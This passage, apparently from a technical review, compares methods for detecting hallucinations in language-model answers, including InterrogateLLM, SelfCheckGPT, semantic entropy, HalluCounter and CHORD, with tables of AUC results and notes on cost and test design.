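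This failure is easy to avoid by checking for refusals before the backward step. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025), which presents a dataset of hallucinations, uses a separate prompt to detect refusals and treats them as error-free.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Yehuda and colleagues suggest extending the method to *retrieval-augmented generation* as a next step. In this approach, a search finds relevant documents and the model answers from them. They do not appear to have published this extension.

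Es, James and colleagues (2023) had already used a very similar calculation for these systems, but for a different purpose. In *Ragas*, they have a model write several questions from an answer and average their cosine similarity to the original question, also with ada-002. They call this score "answer relevance" and state that it does not take factuality into account. To check an answer against the documents, they split it into separate statements and ask a model whether the documents support each one. In a test on 50 Wikipedia pages, this check agreed with human judges in 95% of comparisons, and answer relevance agreed in 78%.

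The planned extension would show the backward model the document. This should help with facts the model can reproduce in only one direction, but it would not necessarily expose an answer that contradicts the document. If the document gives a product's launch date as May and the answer is "The product launches in June", the question about the launch date can still be reconstructed from that answer.

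*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) judges the score unsuitable as a reliable metric, even of relevance, and raises particular concerns about cosine similarity. *ragR* (2026), an R package, still includes the score alongside a separate check of whether the documents support the answer.

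## Comparison with SelfCheckGPT and later detectors

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales published in 2023, is the main baseline in the InterrogateLLM tests. SelfCheckGPT checks for inconsistency among several answers to one question, whereas InterrogateLLM checks for it among several questions reconstructed from one answer.

### How SelfCheckGPT checks an answer

SelfCheckGPT has several versions, which differ in how they compare the answers. Yehuda and colleagues used the prompt version, in which a language model makes the comparison. It works as follows:

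1. The forward model answers the question.
2. The same model answers the same question $N$ more times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. A judge model reads one sentence of the original answer next to one of the new answers and decides whether the new answer supports the sentence. It does this for every pairing of a sentence with a new answer.
4. The method averages the verdicts.

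If the original answer has $M$ sentences, and $x_{mn}$ is 0 when new answer $n$ supports sentence $m$ and 1 when it does not, the score is

$$S = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_{mn}$$

A high score suggests a hallucination. Suppose the model has invented a cast for *Jumanji*. If five new answers give five other casts, the judge finds no support for the original answer and the score is 1. If four of the five repeat the invented cast, the score is 0.2 and the false answer appears correct.

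GPT-3 judged all answers, including those from the Llama-2 models. The description of the baseline gives neither $N$ nor the flagging threshold. Most answers about films, books and capitals fit into one sentence, so the judge has to accept or reject a whole cast list at once. Checking each sentence separately therefore helps little here, though it can locate an error in a long answer.

### Errors that repeat from sample to sample

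Yehuda and colleagues report that the new answers often contained the same mistake as the first one, so SelfCheckGPT missed the hallucination. They argue that reconstructing the question from the answer helps because the model is no longer responding to the question that led to the mistake. They do not say how many errors repeated.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's wrong first-choice answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

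They did not test SelfCheckGPT, but they did test *semantic entropy*, a close relative that also resamples the answer. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Here $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. Seven answers of "Canberra" and three of "Sydney" give an entropy of 0.61. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are all "Sydney" or all "Canberra".

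The table shows the range of AUCs over four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
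| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows partly from the definition, which selects errors on which the samples agree, since semantic entropy measures only agreement. Its score falls below 0.5 because true answers vary slightly more than these errors do. The drop for the other detectors is more informative because they do not compare samples.

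How much this hurts a detector overall depends on how common such errors are. If a share $s$ of the false answers is self-consistent, then

$$AUC = s \cdot AUC_{con} + (1-s) \cdot AUC_{inc}$$

where the two AUCs on the right are for self-consistent and inconsistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, semantic entropy scores 0.52 and 0.92. Its overall AUC would be 0.84 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.72 if half were. SelfCheckGPT's AUCs of 0.78 to 0.82 on films suggest that most of the film errors did change between samples, although the detector and the data are different.

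Reconstructing the question can also miss a repeated error, because some wrong answers still lead the model back to the original question. Testing whether InterrogateLLM catches more of these errors than SelfCheckGPT would require scoring both on the self-consistent errors alone, which neither Yehuda and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues did.

The evidence for using a second model is better. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues also found that the most useful second model was large and came from a different family. These results support InterrogateLLM's ensemble, but they would equally support a version of SelfCheckGPT that samples from several models.

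### The margins in the original tests

Yehuda and colleagues describe their improvement over SelfCheckGPT as "sizeable". The table compares the AUCs, with InterrogateLLM's lead in brackets.

| Task | Forward model | SelfCheckGPT | InterrogateLLM, same model in both directions | InterrogateLLM, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | GPT-3 | 0.782 | 0.817 (+0.035) | 0.818 (+0.036) |
| Films | Llama-2 7B | 0.820 | 0.823 (+0.003) | 0.874 (+0.054) |
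| Films | Llama-2 13B | 0.794 | 0.801 (+0.007) | 0.842 (+0.048) |
| Books | GPT-3 | 0.685 | 0.709 (+0.024) | 0.710 (+0.025) |
| Books | Llama-2 7B | 0.784 | 0.761 (−0.023) | 0.822 (+0.038) |
| Books | Llama-2 13B | 0.751 | 0.771 (+0.020) | 0.807 (+0.056) |
| Capitals | Llama-2 7B | 0.963 | 0.959 (−0.004) | 0.951 (−0.012) |
| Capitals | Llama-2 13B | 0.934 | 0.995 (+0.061) | 0.992 (+0.058) |

On films and books, InterrogateLLM's average lead in AUC is 0.011 with one model and 0.043 with the ensemble, so much of the margin comes from adding other models. With 3,000 answers, each film AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the single-model leads of 0.003 and 0.007 on films could easily be due to chance.

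The results for GPT-3's answers are the best evidence that the backward step itself helps. SelfCheckGPT and single-model InterrogateLLM both used only GPT-3, and InterrogateLLM scored 0.035 higher on films and 0.024 higher on books. Adding the two Llama-2 models improved the scores very little, presumably because they know less about films and books than GPT-3 does.

For the Llama-2 answers, SelfCheckGPT also used an outside model, GPT-3, to judge whether the samples agreed. But that task only requires comparing two texts, whereas a backward model has to recall which film or book fits the answer. With GPT-3 as its only backward model, InterrogateLLM led SelfCheckGPT by 0.004 and 0.012 on the Llama-2 film answers and by 0.044 and 0.053 on the book answers. One better-informed backward model was therefore enough for a clear gain on books, but the gain on films required the ensemble.

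A fairer test would give SelfCheckGPT samples from all three models as well. Tan and colleagues mention several methods that compare answers from two models in this way, which require 10 to 20 extra answers per question. Without that test, we cannot tell how much of the ensemble's lead depends on reconstructing the question from the answer.

InterrogateLLM's single-model lead on films is larger in balanced accuracy, at 0.055 for GPT-3, 0.116 for Llama-2 7B and 0.057 for Llama-2 13B. The two detectors rank the Llama-2 7B answers almost equally well, so most of the 0.116 must come from their thresholds, and a better threshold might have closed much of the gap.

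SelfCheckGPT and InterrogateLLM also improve on a crude check by less than their complexity suggests. On the film answers from Llama-2 7B, comparing the embeddings of the question and the answer gives an AUC of 0.770. SelfCheckGPT, which resamples and judges answers, scores 0.050 higher, and InterrogateLLM, with five reconstructions by the same model, scores 0.053 higher.

### What each check costs

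InterrogateLLM needs five reconstructions with one backward model and fifteen with the ensemble. It also embeds the questions, which takes little compute. For an answer of $M$ sentences, SelfCheckGPT needs $N$ new answers and $M \times N$ judgements. With $N=5$, that is 10 model calls for a one-sentence answer and 55 for a ten-sentence answer.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to how much compute each method uses. A reconstructed film question is about ten words long and a judgement can be a single word, but each new answer from SelfCheckGPT may list two dozen actors. However, every InterrogateLLM call must also process the example pairs in the backward prompt. For long answers, InterrogateLLM should use less compute because the number of reconstructions does not grow with the number of sentences.

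Yehuda and colleagues report a total running time of about 3.44 hours for the three datasets. This fits a single round of reconstructions by the three backward models, since 6,181 answers at two seconds each take 3.43 hours. With $K=5$, each answer would take up to ten seconds and all three datasets about 17 hours, unless the reconstructions ran in parallel.

One reconstruction from each of the three models is good enough for many purposes. In this low-compute setting, InterrogateLLM still has a higher AUC than SelfCheckGPT on the film answers from all three forward models, by 0.014 to 0.025.

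### HalluCounter: a low F1 but a high AUC

Two other groups have since used InterrogateLLM as a baseline for their own detectors. *HalluCounter* (Urlana, Kanumolu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that uses several answers to the same question. A smaller language model first estimates whether each answer fits the question and whether the answers support or contradict one another. The classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns in these estimates indicate a hallucination, so HalluCounter is not a zero-resource method.

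They tested it on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and on a mix of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website. A language model labelled the training answers as accurate or hallucinated. In a trial of 500 samples, its labels matched those of human annotators 89.4% of the time.

The preprint compares the detectors only by F1, which depends on the threshold. The version that Urlana and colleagues published in December 2025 adds AUC and balanced accuracy, and the detectors compare very differently on these metrics.

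| Detector | Jeopardy: F1 | Jeopardy: balanced accuracy | Jeopardy: AUC | Kaggle: F1 | Kaggle: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.651 | 0.687 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.427 | 0.697 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
| HalluCounter | 0.743 | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.782 | 0.760 |

Urlana and colleagues say that HalluCounter beats InterrogateLLM by 21% on average, which is the difference in F1. But InterrogateLLM has the highest average AUC across the two datasets, at 0.856, compared with 0.790 for HalluCounter and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT. It ranks the answers at least as well as SelfCheckGPT on both datasets, and its poor F1 on Jeopardy depends on the threshold.

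A detector can have a low F1 but a reasonable balanced accuracy if few answers are false and it raises many false alarms. If 170 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector that catches 80% of the false answers and passes 60% of the true ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 but an F1 of 0.43, because most of the answers it flags are true. Another that catches 45% and passes 95% has the same balanced accuracy and an F1 of 0.53. These numbers are only an illustration, but InterrogateLLM can be expected to raise many false alarms on Jeopardy.

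The reason is that Jeopardy clues are indirect. A clue might describe Copernicus by his nationality, his profession or the title of his book, and the answer "Copernicus" does not reveal which of these the clue used. Even when the answer is right, the reconstruction will probably differ from the clue and score low, so a fixed threshold will flag many correct answers. The AUC falls less as long as false answers score even lower.

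The Kaggle results need more caution because the F1 and balanced accuracy columns are identical to three decimal places for every detector in the comparison. This suggests a copying error in at least one column. An AUC of 0.899 is also surprisingly high for a collection that includes mathematics, given how badly models reconstruct questions from answers that are only numbers.

### CHORD: a wider test on newer models

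Deng and colleagues ran InterrogateLLM and other detectors on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (MBPP), tasks that require calling software tools (xLAM) and four sets of factual or conversational questions.

InterrogateLLM had the highest average AUROC of the six training-free detectors on each of the eight models. Its averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.74, compared with 0.69 to 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.79 to 0.83 for CHORD, the detector that the study introduces. The table gives scores averaged over all eight models.

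| Task | Semantic entropy | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (four sets) | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.802 |
| School mathematics | 0.721 | 0.730 | 0.830 |
| Programming | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| Tool use | 0.730 | 0.742 | 0.856 |
| All seven sets | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.804 |

InterrogateLLM beats semantic entropy by only about 0.01 on most tasks, and its one clear advantage is on programming (0.037). For programming and tool use, Deng and colleagues had to change the method, asking the model to reconstruct the user's goal rather than the wording of the request. They acknowledge that this may depart from the method's intended use. The result suggests that working backwards from the answer can be useful beyond factual questions, but it is not a test of the original prompt on such tasks.

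Their version is also simpler in other ways. The formula for the score is

$$s(Q, A) = -\text{Sim}(Q, \tilde{Q})$$

where $\tilde{Q}$ is a single reconstructed question. It has no average over five reconstructions, and the description mentions neither rising temperatures nor an ensemble. Semantic entropy, by contrast, used ten extra answers per question. If InterrogateLLM really ran with one reconstruction, it was both slightly better and much cheaper, and the full method might do better still.

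InterrogateLLM scores well on mathematics despite failing on bare numbers because models usually write out their working on math problems. For example, if a solution mentions apples, their price and the number of children, the backward model can recover most of the question.

In these results, semantic entropy's average AUROC rose from 0.697 on the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.721 on the 70-billion-parameter one. It should have fallen if the share of self-consistent errors grows with model size. This does not contradict Tan and colleagues' finding, because the models come from different releases and the tasks are more varied than those they used.

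CHORD did not include SelfCheckGPT as a baseline, so its results cannot confirm or overturn the original comparison. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) separately benchmarked two other versions of SelfCheckGPT in *OpenHalDet*. On Llama 3.2 3B, these versions averaged AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.68, about the same as a simple measure of word overlap between sampled answers (0.69).

CHORD scored 0.089 higher than InterrogateLLM, but it requires access to the model's internal activations, which users of a closed commercial model cannot see, and training on labelled answers. Deng and colleagues trained it on two model families and tested it on the third, so it does not need labels for the model it checks. Four older trained detectors scored close to 0.5 under the same conditions. When training and test answers came from the same model and only the type of task was new, these four averaged between 0.64 and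 0.68, still below InterrogateLLM's 0.715, while CHORD reached 0.780.
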